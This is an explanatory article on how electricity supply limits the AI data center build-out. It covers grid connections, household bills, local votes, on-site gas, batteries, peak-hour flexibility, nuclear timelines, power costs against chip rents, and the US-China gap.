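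Households can reasonably worry about their bills, but whether bills rise depends on the data center's contract. Suppose a utility builds lines and substations for a data center and has to recover $100 million a year for them. If it spreads the cost over a million households, each pays $100 more a year. If the data center pays $120 million a year for its connection, the extra $20 million can reduce everyone else's bills. Households also face a risk if the data center closes early, because power lines last for decades and the remaining customers may have to keep paying for them.

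These votes are poor evidence of what the average American town would decide, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opposition is already strong. They also bind only the places that voted, so a developer can go to another county, and 41 measures leave most of the country open.

However, the best sites are hard to replace because few places are close to a strong power line with spare capacity. When voters close one of these sites, projects move to others that need more new equipment or a longer wait. The near-unanimous results could also encourage campaigns elsewhere. Local opposition is therefore more likely to raise costs and slow construction than to stop it, unless states start to pass similar restrictions.

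### Ways around the grid

Some developers are building their own power plants. O'Sullivan reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google have signed large agreements for gas turbines, often for use at the data centers themselves. Generating power on site avoids the queue for a grid connection, but developers still face the backlog of turbine orders. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds from satellite tracking that many on-site gas projects, most of them in the United States, are still at an early stage.

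An AI data center's power demand can change very quickly, because thousands of chips training a model may calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results. On a large grid, other customers' demand helps smooth out these swings, though very large ones are dangerous there too. A small on-site power plant has to follow the swings by itself, and turbines can't change their output that fast.

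Gas plants also make local consent harder to get because they pollute the air near the people whose permission the developer needs. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's forecast of that increase. Electricity use would roughly double, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 18 percent, but that would not reduce the pollution near a new gas plant.

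Batteries can absorb swings in a data center's power demand. They can also supply it for a few hours while the grid is busy and recharge at night. The IEA projects that operators could install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries at data centers by 2030, according to currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. That is about a fifth of the 120 gigawatts of new data center capacity. But batteries only store electricity, so they can't replace a power plant or make up for a line that is too small all year.

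Using less electricity at peak hours may help more. In the district with the 1,000-megawatt lines, suppose demand without the data center exceeds 700 megawatts in only 200 hours a year. The data center could connect at once if it agreed to cut its use in those hours by up to 200 of its 300 megawatts. These cuts would total at most 1.5 percent of its annual electricity use, and with a large enough battery or backup generator, it could make them without reducing its computing.

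The IEA estimates that it is technically possible to make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues with such flexible connections and technology that gets more out of existing lines. Grid operators would have to change their rules and be sure that a data center will cut its use when asked.

Only some AI work can stop on request. A developer can pause a training run or, as Anthropic does, schedule it outside the busiest hours. Work is harder to delay when a programmer is waiting for an agent's answer, but the operator can send that work to a data center in another region. Flexibility therefore costs less for an operator with spare computing capacity elsewhere than for one whose data centers are all full, as many were in 2026.

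Developers can often build elsewhere, too. Models can be trained far from customers, and sending a model's answers across a continent adds only a fraction of a second. The new site still needs fiber connections, workers and a willing community.

Nuclear power won't help soon. Data center operators have signed conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories. These agreements grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts by spring 2026, according to the IEA. But the buyers pay only if the reactors work, and O'Sullivan doesn't expect any to be running before the next decade. Google's agreement with the reactor company Kairos is for 500 megawatts by 2035, half of what a one-gigawatt data center needs.

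### Why operators will pay for expensive power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. An H100 uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour, and it rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October. If the price of electricity doubled, the operator would need only about 4 percent more rent to cover the increase.

Waiting for a grid connection can cost a data center operator far more than paying extra for on-site power. By Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, a gigawatt supports computing power equal to about 890,000 H100s. If customers rent that capacity 80 percent of the time, at $2.74 an hour per H100 equivalent, they pay about $17 billion a year. The data center's electricity costs about $700 million a year. On-site power at double the price would add another $700 million a year, but the operator may start collecting rent a year sooner.

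This comparison exaggerates the benefit of hurrying. Most of the rent repays the cost of the chips, and an operator that expects a delay can put off buying them or install them elsewhere. Rents would also be lower without the shortage. But even a tenth of $17 billion is more than twice the extra cost of the electricity.

High gas prices are therefore unlikely to stop many data centers, because expensive fuel is only a minor problem for an operator that can get a turbine. The war in the Middle East pushed gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since 2022–23, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

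Factories and ordinary utilities compete with data centers for equipment but can't pay several times the usual price for a transformer, so they may wait longer. Cloud companies outbid device makers for memory in the same way. But electricity customers vote in local elections, and their votes could eventually cost AI companies more than the transformers do.

### The United States and China

China adds generation and lines on a much larger scale. According to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*, China will account for almost half of the world's growth in electricity demand in the coming years, and all the advanced economies together for about a fifth. World demand is growing by about 1,100 TWh a year, so China's share of the growth is roughly 500 TWh. China therefore expects to supply about as much extra electricity in one year as all the world's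 data centers will need in five.

Chinese companies can get power more easily than American companies, which have better access to advanced chips but often struggle to connect them to the grid. Export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can get, but abundant electricity partly makes up for this, since a company can run a larger number of less efficient chips.

The IEA expects American investment in fossil-fuel power plants to overtake China's in 2026. High turbine prices inflate the American figure, while policy changes and expensive gas are reducing the Chinese one, and neither figure includes solar or wind power. The forecast therefore doesn't mean that the United States is catching up in electricity supply.

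### How long power could hold back the build-out

Electricity shortages have so far mostly delayed the build-out rather than stopped it. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. In January, TSMC's managers ranked electricity as a smaller bottleneck than wafers. Late data center capacity reduced Microsoft's spending forecast by only about 3 percent in October, and electricity shortages may not have caused all of the delay.

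Connecting data centers to the grid could get harder over the next few years, because companies have already taken many of the sites with spare capacity and the data centers they planned in 2026 are larger. If chip production keeps growing faster than grid connections, power could replace chips as the scarcest part of the build-out. Operators would then postpone orders for accelerators and memory, because a chip that is useful for six years loses a sixth of that time if it spends a year in a warehouse. These delays could end the chip shortage while customers still wanted more computing.

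Transformers and turbines could become easier to get around the end of the decade as manufacturers expand. In crowded places such as Northern Virginia, power lines may stay scarce well into the 2030s, since a wider grid expansion takes 10 to 15 years. But a local shortage doesn't imply a national one. Developers that can supply their own power, cut their use at peak hours or move to another region will probably keep building, though later and at a higher cost than planned.
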